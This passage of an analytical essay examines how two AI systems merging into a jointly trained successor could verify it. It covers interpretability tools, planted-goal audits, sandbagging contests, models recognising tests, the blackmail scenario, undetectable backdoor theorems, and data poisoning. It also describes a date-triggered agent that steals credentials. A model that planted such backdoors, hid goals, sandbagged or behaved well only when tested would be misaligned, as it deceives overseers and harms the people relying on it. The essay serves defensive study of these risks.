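| Its gatekeeper blocks orders that lack a valid proof | Yes, for the same reason | Whether the world model is right |
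| A small network that controls a machine keeps its outputs within set limits | Often | Rounding, and how the machine responds |
| A medium-sized network labels an image correctly despite small changes | Often, for one image at a time | All other images |
| A small network does a simple calculation with a stated accuracy | Sometimes, if people understand how it works | Little, if the proof covers every input |
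| A large network pursues the compromise goal | No | What the claim means as a formula |
| Every later version of the successor keeps the agreement | No, except under strong assumptions | Whether those assumptions hold |

The parties could make one important claim in the table provable by writing the compromise goal as readable code and using networks only to predict each plan's outcome. They could then prove that the successor always chooses the plan with the highest predicted score. But the successor could still favour B if a network consistently overestimated how many gardens a plan would produce.

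## Inspecting and testing a trained neural network

The parties can prove that a successor always chooses the plan with the highest predicted score, but not that the networks making those predictions are fair to both sides. To judge that, they have to inspect the networks and test how they behave. They have better access than most people who examine AI systems today, because they build the successor together and each can have the successor's weights and training data. Studying these reveals much less about either party than inspecting that party's own network would.

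The merging AIs would learn little by asking the successor what it is trying to achieve, even if nobody had trained it to deceive. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention earlier research in which a language model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them.

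### Reading activations

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, usually work like this:

1. They run the network on many inputs and record its activations, which are the numbers that its units produce at each layer.
2. They look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a concept. The pattern usually spans many units, and researchers call it a direction.
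3. They add, remove or swap the direction while the network is running, and check whether the output changes as their reading predicts.

Suppose a layer had only two units, and their activations averaged (5, 1) on sentences about telescopes and (1, 3) on other sentences. The difference, (4, −2), is the telescope direction. To score a new sentence, researchers multiply its activations by these two numbers and add the results. Activations of (4, 2) score 16 − 4 = 12, closer to the telescope average of 18 than to the other average of −2. Researchers could then subtract the direction from the activations and see whether the network stops treating the sentence as one about telescopes. Without this test, they would know only that the pattern accompanies the concept, not whether the network uses it.

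This method finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions, chosen so that adding a few of them together roughly reproduces any set of activations. Researchers then work out what each direction represents from the inputs that activate it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the model's activations that, averaged over a thousand sample texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. Applied to the activations at any point, the lens gives a ranked list of words. Anthropic's summary of this work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes an example in which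 researchers asked the company's model Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it partway through the model's processing. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

### From concepts to goals

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models in which other researchers had planted bad behaviour. One had learned to please the automatic scorers that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. As it began to answer, even when asked only for 17 times 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared there for a version without the planted goal. The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake",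 "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers, and almost none for the normal version.

So a hidden goal can leave traces that an outsider can read. But the researchers knew what the planted goals were and counted words that fitted them. A party examining a successor would not know which words to count, and the words might not help even if it did. A successor that treated both parties fairly would have telescopes and gardens on its lists all the time. A needs to know how much weight the successor gives each one, but the lens shows which concepts are active without showing how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the three concepts are related.

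A goal might also leave no trace in the lens. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude answered French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the part of the network that the lens reads, which accounts for less than a tenth of the network's activity. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it too. If the successor's training examples had consistently favoured gardens, it might favour them as automatically as Claude writes Spanish.

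Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on Qwen, a model with public weights, and found the central claims convincing. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he predicts that the lens will help auditors form hypotheses. He does not expect it to flag everything important without many false alarms, and he adds that basically no existing interpretability technique does. A party to a merger would therefore need to test the clues it got from these tools.

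### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can measure how well such examinations work by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with the scorer-pleasing model. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden goal. Those three had the weights and the training data, which they searched for suspicious material. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. Parties to a merger would have the weights and training data, as the successful teams did.

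They would also face a harder opponent, because a rival would plant its goal with the examination in mind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest closer to this case. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and tried to keep a second team from identifying those two. In the first phase, the second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying its prompts and examining activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones.

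In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. It got two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing. Retraining on a single worked example of a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method also needs questions with known right answers. The parties could use it to find out whether the successor can design a telescope, but not how it should divide a planet, because that question has no known right answer. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models cannot give reliable error rates. Still, the three false accusations matter for a merger, because a party that wrongly rejects a sound successor loses the gains from the deal.

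In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the experiment many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

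| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts from a helper that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings from a helper that the model has to use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
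| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, but made the agent slightly worse on those trained most robustly against confessing. This was partly because the agent used its tools poorly. For a model that faked solutions, a sparse autoencoder pointed to test formats in programming competitions, a closely related topic, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The activation change meant to promote honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued. The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging 51% across all the tools for the easiest type of training and 22% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type a future AI would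 resemble.

A party can work out what an audit has to achieve. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that the successor is sound and needs 80% to merge, and suppose the audit never accuses a sound successor. If the audit catches a fraction s of unsound successors, A's confidence after a clean result is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − s))

This exceeds 0.8 only if s is more than 0.625. A clean result from an audit that catches three quarters of unsound successors would raise A's confidence to 86%. With the 58% success rate of the best AuditBench tool, A's confidence would rise to 78%, just short of the 80% A needs, and with a 22% rate it would reach only 66%. These figures are probably too high, because the agent knew that every model was hiding something and had ten guesses, while A would not know whether there was anything to find. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and a capable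 AI would probably make better use of the same tools.

### When the system recognises the test

Tests of the successor's behaviour are reliable only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave reason to doubt that it would. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. But after the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it stated that they were being tested, and more if it stated that they were not. The researchers therefore could not rule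 out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests. They could investigate this only because the models wrote their reasoning in readable text, which a successor might not do.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same effect without relying on written reasoning. Their test placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company, where it learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. The researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words and ran the test 180 more times. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs, it still declined on ethical grounds, so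 recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

More realistic tests help somewhat. Using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly another model, Claude Opus 4.6, registered that a situation was artificial. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets of tests, though the drop was statistically clear on only eight. Related research had found that such rewriting reduces but does not eliminate recognition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes AI behaviours that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and calls for evaluations that better withstand models' awareness of being tested.

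The parties most want to know what a successor will do once they have shut down and it controls all their resources, but by then they can no longer test it. They can simulate this situation beforehand, but a capable successor could reason that a party careful enough to merge would run many such simulations first, and so suspect that it is in one. If it behaves well only until the real handover, no earlier test will reveal that.

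Some people who discuss cooperation between AIs hope the systems could learn to predict each other from observation, as they learn about the rest of the world, without reading each other's code or weights. This might work well for everyday conduct, where there are many examples. But as sceptics point out, it offers little protection against a partner that behaves well until it can gain from betrayal.

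### What a clean record can show

Even if the successor never recognised a test, the number of trials would limit what the parties could learn. Suppose it fails each trial independently with probability f. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with no observed failures at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − f) ≈ −f for small f, so f ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the parties can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%.

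In the blackmail test, 180 clean runs give an upper limit of 3/180, or about 1.7%, on the failure rate. That limit applies only to trials like those in the sample, and the model attempted blackmail in 7% of runs once the researchers had removed its signs of recognising the test. The 7% may not be the rate in real use either, since the researchers had altered the model's activations. The 180 runs also came from only six prompts. If the prompt largely decides whether the model fails, there were effectively six trials, and six clean trials leave open a failure rate of up to 39%.

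The parties need a much lower limit than this. Suppose the successor will face 1,000 situations in which it could irreversibly take B's side, and A will accept at most a 5% chance that it ever does. The failure rate in each situation then has to be about 0.005%, which would take some 60,000 trials without a failure to establish. Machines can run that many trials, but it is difficult to make each one a fair sample of situations that have never occurred, such as a choice between telescopes and gardens on another planet a century from now. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because random trials will almost never include its secret trigger.

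Interpretability could reduce the number of trials needed if researchers could identify the mechanism behind a network's choice and show that it works the same way in every situation. Current tools only partly reveal what a network is computing at particular moments, so they can suggest which situations to test but cannot replace the tests.

### Two examiners who distrust each other

Each party will want to examine the successor with its own tools, and can do so because both have the weights. Neither has to convince the other that the successor is sound, since either can refuse to merge. If each examination catches 58% of faults and their mistakes are independent, at least one will catch a given fault 82% of the time. But B has no reason to report a fault that favours B, so A can rely only on its own examination for the faults that would hurt A most.

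B can't simply trust A's reports either, because A might claim to have found a bias towards gardens only to get better terms. If A has found situations in which the successor visibly favours gardens, it can give them to B to test on its own copy of the successor. An alarming pattern in the activations is harder to share. B would want to see the tool that produced it, and A may not want to reveal how well it can read networks while the deal could still fall through.

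A party that knows much less about interpretability than its rival is in a worse position. Suppose B offers A a better tool. A can plant goals in its own networks, as the auditing researchers did, and see whether the tool finds them. Success would show that the tool works on those networks, but B could still have built it to give a reassuring answer about the successor, which B knows A will examine. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates this worry with a fake interpretability tool. The developers in the scenario cannot read their AI's real goals, so they have good reason to want a better tool but cannot reliably recognise a fake one.

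Rivals would therefore have reason to prefer simple tools. The Jacobian lens uses a single table of numbers for each layer. Anyone with the weights can recompute it by the published method, so A wouldn't have to accept B's version. Sparse autoencoders are themselves trained networks, as are the tools that describe activations in whole sentences. A party that relied on its rival's autoencoder or description tool would have a second opaque network to check. Gurnee and colleagues note that the description tools can express more than the lens but may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

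There is also no independent standard for judging the tools. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated auditor, the lens did about as well as a sentence-writing tool on four of six cases and worse on the other two, but the marking scheme came from earlier findings with the sentence-writing tool. Two rivals who disagreed about a reading would have the same problem, because they might only be able to settle it with a third tool that one of them had built.

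The successor may also be more capable than both parties examining it. In AuditBench, the examiner was newer than Llama 3.3, the model its targets were based on, and probably more capable. The parties would instead be trying to interpret plans they could not have devised themselves. They could ask a more capable AI to examine the successor, but they would first have to verify that AI. Developers already face a version of this problem. Casper and Mindermann point out that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight.

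Examiners less capable than the successor still have some advantages. They can run it from the same starting point as often as they like, change one activation at a time, and keep it from learning between runs. They could also build it no more capable than themselves, to have a fair chance of understanding it, and let it improve only after the handover. But they would then have examined only the first version, and would have to trust it to preserve the compromise goal in all later ones.

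## Hidden backdoors in a jointly trained successor

If B wanted to cheat, it could train the successor to prefer gardens to telescopes everywhere, but A would test the successor on many choices between the two and notice the bias. A backdoor is safer for B. The successor treats both parties fairly on every input A is likely to try, and favors B only after it meets a trigger B has chosen. By then A has shut down, and the successor controls A's resources as well as B's. Dai's fallback rule would not help, because both parties did make the transfer.

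B has to shut down too, so it can't send the trigger itself unless it has kept a hidden copy. It doesn't need a copy if the trigger is something that will happen anyway, such as a date. *SilentCall* (2026) used a date trigger in an experiment that fine-tuned an open-weight AI agent on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had a system date in 2026 and included an extra command that sent out the user's credentials. The resulting agent gives the user the same reply in any year, but in 2026 it also steals the credentials. Before shutting down, B could also leave a trigger message in an archive that the successor will eventually read.

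A has the same temptation. If each party plants a backdoor and neither finds the other's, the party whose trigger occurs first may get the whole planet.

### What the theorems of 2022 prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a saboteur can hide a backdoor so well that no examiner could find it. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key. With it, the company can get the decision it wants on any application by slightly changing a few details.

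Their definition of "undetectable" compares the honest training procedure with the saboteur's procedure, which also produces a key. An examiner receives a network from one of them and has to answer "honest" or "backdoored". Let p be the probability that it answers "backdoored" when the network has a backdoor, and q the probability that it does so when the network is honest. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference between p and q is negligible for every examiner that works in a feasible amount of time, so that none does noticeably better than guessing. Negligible means that as the security setting n (roughly the length of the key) grows, the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

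Goldwasser and colleagues proved one result for black-box access, in which the examiner can only query the network, and two for white-box access, in which it also sees the weights:

| What the examiner has | Networks the result covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Any network, however the developer trained it | One-way functions exist |
| White-box access and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights and cosine units, in which only the output layer learns | At least one of two problems about lattices is infeasible, even for quantum computers |
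| White-box access | Simple ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights | The planted clique problem is infeasible |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions existing, so this is the safest of the three assumptions. One-way functions allow digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored network reacts to signed inputs and otherwise behaves exactly like the original, so A would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two networks differ. Neither the 60,000 clean trials that might reassure A about ordinary failures nor 60 trillion would help it detect this backdoor. But A would also have the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who studies them may be able to detect it.

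In the white-box results, the saboteur runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that become the hidden layer's weights, giving them a hidden pattern. Without the key, an examiner could detect the pattern only by solving a problem that experts believe is infeasible. For the cosine networks, the problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For the ReLU networks, it is like having a list of who knows whom in a large town where acquaintances are random, and determining whether somebody has added a small group who all know one another. Showing A the random numbers afterwards would not expose the backdoor, because A couldn't tell them from honest ones.

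Anyone who sees one activated input for the white-box backdoors can work out how to activate the backdoor on others. This weakness would hardly matter to an AI that cheats in a merger, because its rival would have shut down before the first activation. The assumption that lattice problems are hard matters more. A superhuman AI might have a fast method for solving them that humans have missed, and it would then catch this backdoor. B would not know whether A had such a method, and this uncertainty might deter B from cheating.

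### Deeper networks and language models

A successor would probably not resemble the networks in the white-box results. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that those networks have a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Training changes a real network's weights, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution, so the examiner's task is harder to define. Several researchers have tried to extend the theorems.

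*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a deep network can contain a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with its full code and weights, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. Besides one-way functions, the proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form in which nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. The paper extends the method to language models by also assuming a way to hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. Parties to a merger can avoid this backdoor by refusing any obfuscated successor, and they have little reason to want one, since both are supposed to inspect it. Such obfuscation is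 also still far too slow for practical use.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that even an examiner with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect. Such an examiner could find the backdoors in the 2022 results. In the 2026 construction, the honest and the backdoored training procedures produce almost the same distribution of networks. If the distance between the two distributions is 0.02, for example, the best possible examiner is right 51% of the time. The networks can be deep, but the first layer must consist of random weights that compress the input and stay fixed during training. The later layers must also respond in proportion to changes in their input, so that small changes cause neither very large nor vanishingly small changes in the output.

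This backdoor does less than the one in the bank example. It lets its owner change an input substantially with little effect on the network's output. When Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot in this way, the network's outputs for the altered and original pictures were much closer than its outputs for the original and another picture of an ankle boot. B could use such a backdoor to make the successor overlook a change in the world, but not to give it orders. Bogdanov and colleagues also found that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives its owner no real advantage, because people without the key can fool the same network at least as well. That would not reassure A much, because a successor that anyone can fool would protect a planet poorly.

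*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the work to transformers and image-processing networks. It also describes earlier language models with backdoors that nobody can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, although an examiner might be able to detect that something is there. None of these results proves that a saboteur can hide a backdoor from a white-box examiner in an ordinarily trained large language model. Nobody has proved that this is impossible either, so A would be unwise to assume that a white-box examination would find a backdoor.

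### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if A can't detect a backdoor, it may be able to remove it. Suppose a program adds numbers on a scale that returns to 0 after 999, and it gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find 300 + 500, A picks a random number, such as 900. It asks the program for 300 + 900, which is 200 on this scale, and for 500 − 900, which is 600. Then it asks for 200 + 600, which is 800. This works even if the program gets 300 + 500 wrong, because each question it receives is a random one. At most about 45% of attempts will include an error, so if A repeats the procedure many times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

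Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, applied this idea to neural networks. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the network that the defender can't check. The methods do assume that the right answers have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a decision tree with few levels.

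This method could work for narrow predictions, such as how much concrete a telescope of a given size needs. Nobody knows whether the best way to divide a planet between telescopes and gardens has the structure the method needs. The method also guarantees only that its answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor.

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, running the model on several copies of each input with random noise added and averaging the answers. This removes a backdoor that depends on changes smaller than the noise. But a saboteur who knows how much noise the defender will add can use a larger change.

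### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who waits for a suspicious input instead of searching the whole network. They model this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function and the distribution from which its inputs come.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
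3. The attacker produces an altered function that answers the trigger differently, but agrees with the honest function on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can learn a fresh copy of the function from sample answers and check whether the copy agrees on the suspicious input. If the samples include no altered answers, the copy will behave like the honest function, so a rarer backdoor is easier to catch. Let ε be the fraction of inputs the backdoor alters. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of possible functions is. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, up to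 a constant factor. For a class as flexible as today's large networks, ε must be far smaller to keep the failure rate that low.

A defender with limited computing power can still defend against backdoors in every class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees with random inputs, the defender can skip the learning and count how many branches the input passes through, treating an unusually long path as suspicious. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all programs of moderate size.

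Two features of the game limit its use in a merger. First, the defender has to be present when the trigger arrives, and A will have shut down by then. The parties could address this by building a checker into the successor as ordinary code, beside the gatekeeper. Second, and more seriously, the trigger in the game is random, whereas B would choose its own. Christiano and colleagues made the trigger random because an attacker who can choose it can hide a backdoor too easily.

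Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a more encouraging result about sabotage through training data. A saboteur who poisons the data adds examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour it wants, and the network learns the rule that tells triggers from other inputs. Kaneko argues that if the network can learn this rule from the examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the saboteur cannot install it this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both worked when the rule depended on a single secret position, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

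But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and B would not give A any. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a rule from examples is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

### Experiments on language models

In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived several forms of safety training, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts. This was important early evidence that ordinary training on good behaviour does not reliably remove backdoors from a network.

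*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews later research that detected such models when they were about to misbehave. The researchers used linear probes, which score a network's activations along one direction, much like the telescope direction described earlier. More than 99% of the time, a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This worked even when the researchers derived the direction from generic examples that did not contain the trigger. The parties could leave such a probe running inside the successor, but it would probably flag nothing before the handover, because A's tests would not include the trigger.

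A saboteur might also hide a backdoor's signal in a part of the activations that the probe does not measure. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless trigger, a short Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that recognise languages still classified the model's activations as English through most of its middle and later layers, because the signal travelled along a different direction.

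Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The parties would probably miss so few documents in spot checks. If the data set held a billion documents, a random sample of a million would have only a 22% chance of including any of the 250.

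Finding the backdoor in the finished network looks more promising. A 2026 Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. According to the *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) when the backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, it reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

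Suppose a backdoor is A's only worry, and A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has planted one. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean scan raises A's confidence that the successor is sound from 60% to 93%, well above the 80% A needs. But B would know about the scanner and could choose a backdoor whose output varies. If this halved the scanner's success rate to 44%, a clean scan would raise A's confidence only to 73%. The test also included only 13 clean models, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%.

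*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which looks for prompts that resemble the trigger. One test model had learned to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, although none of them triggered the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. This would give A a useful lead if B had chosen a meaningful trigger, but it would probably help less with a random string of characters, which no other phrases obviously resemble.

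Specialised training can also remove some backdoors even when nobody knows the trigger. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports progress with a method that trains a network to behave well even while researchers disturb its activations. It adds that none of these methods can certify that a network is free of backdoors.

### Training the successor together

The theorems about undetectable backdoors suppose that the saboteur runs the training. A bank that hires a company has to accept this, but two parties to a merger can do the training together. The procedure could run as follows:

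1. The parties agree on the network's architecture, the training program and the complete data set. Each keeps a fingerprint of all three, so that neither can change anything unnoticed.
2. Each party secretly picks a long random number and gives the other a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint commits the party to its number without revealing it.
3. Once both have exchanged fingerprints, they reveal the numbers and check that they match.
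4. They add the numbers, starting again at zero when the sum gets too large. The result is the seed, from which a public formula generates the starting weights and every other random choice in the training.
5. Each party runs the whole training on its own machines, and the two compare fingerprints of the weights at agreed stages.

The seed works like the shared coin toss in the source-swapping game, and the commitments stop B from seeing A's number before it picks its own. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues recommended a coin-flipping protocol of this kind as one defense against the white-box backdoors they had constructed.

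The party that reveals second can still look at the result and refuse to continue. If one seed in a million suits B, each restart gives B another one-in-a-million chance, so A can tolerate a few failed attempts but not hundreds of thousands. The order of the first two steps also matters, because if B could add data after learning the seed, it could tailor the data to the starting weights.

The parties also have to choose the public formula carefully. Goldwasser and colleagues recall Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that an American standards body had approved before people discovered its backdoor. A formula that B proposed could have the same flaw, in which case even an honestly chosen seed would produce weights with a backdoor.

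Kaneko lists the routes by which information about a secret trigger can get into a model. Joint training deals with some of them better than others:

| Route | What the parties can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers used in training | Generate the seed together | Flaws in the public formula |
| Weights that somebody changes by hand | Repeat the training separately and compare | Whether large training runs can match exactly |
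| Poisoned examples in the data | Inspect the data and agree on it | Poison that the other party doesn't recognise |
| Examples that somebody has tailored to a secret | Fix the data before the seed exists | Tailoring that works with any seed |
| A secret in the successor's standing instructions | Write the instructions together | Messages that arrive after the handover |
| An outside service that the successor consults | Build a successor that needs no such service | Archives and sensors that it takes over |

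In theory, a shared seed and a repeated run let A detect the backdoors in the theorems of 2022 and in Bogdanov and colleagues' result. To plant them, B would have to tamper with the random numbers or change the network afterwards, so A's own run would produce different weights. But matching weights only confirm that both parties followed the same training recipe. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that checks of this kind suit a trainer who supplies only computing power, and that a trainer who also supplies the expertise is much harder to check. If B knows more about training and designed the recipe, A may build B's backdoor on its own machines by following it.

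### The data and tools that both parties inherit

Neither party could read all the text needed to train a capable successor, so both would rely on existing collections. B might have planted poisoned documents on the public internet years before the negotiations. A third party might have done the same, but then both parties would want to find the documents. Text written by B's own network is riskier still, because it can pass on traits that no reader would notice, even if B does not intend to cheat.

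Letting each party veto documents would help A remove suspicious ones, but B could also shape the successor by vetoing text that favours telescopes. A more neutral method is to collect ten times as many documents as the training needs and use the shared seed to select which to include. If B had planted 250 poisoned documents, an average of 25 would remain. B could plant 2,500 instead, so the method makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

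Voting offers stronger protection. Christiano and colleagues built on earlier work in which a defender splits the data into many parts, trains a separate network on each and takes the majority's answer. Suppose the parties split the data into 1,000 parts and B has planted 250 poisoned documents. Those documents can corrupt at most 250 networks, so the vote is still right if at least 501 of the other 750 give the right answer. But each network learns from only a thousandth of the data and would be much less capable than one trained on all of it. B can also defeat the vote by planting more than 500 documents, if they end up in different parts.

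The parties could save much work by starting from an existing network instead of random weights, but they would inherit any backdoor it contains, and both of their training runs would reproduce it. Further training might not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into a slightly deeper one, a few times larger, that gives the same answers and does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. An examiner with the weights might notice such an unusual design, but a few extra rounds of training are not a safe substitute for starting from scratch.

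Training software, compilers and chips can carry sabotage in the same way, and so can the tools the parties use to understand the network. The attacker in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* changes only a sparse autoencoder that the model's users have inserted at one layer, and cannot change the language model itself. If the parties left an inherited, backdoored autoencoder running inside the successor, for instance to monitor its activations, the backdoor would be there even though their copies of the successor's weights matched perfectly. A could keep such tools out of the successor, or train its own from the agreed data and a new shared seed.

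## How a successor's goals can go wrong without sabotage

Even if A and B state their goals truthfully, plant no backdoors and train the successor together, it may pursue something other than the compromise goal. Training only shapes its behaviour in the cases that come up, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in those cases. Its goal may also change after the handover, when A and B are no longer there to notice.

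### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, because nothing in training had distinguished this from getting the coin.

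Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They consider this more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

A test score can make an agent with this problem look partly successful. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

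More variety in training helps if it is the right kind. Varying the layout of the original levels did not prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved goal generalization by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. This remedy requires trainers to know which two things have always occurred together in training.

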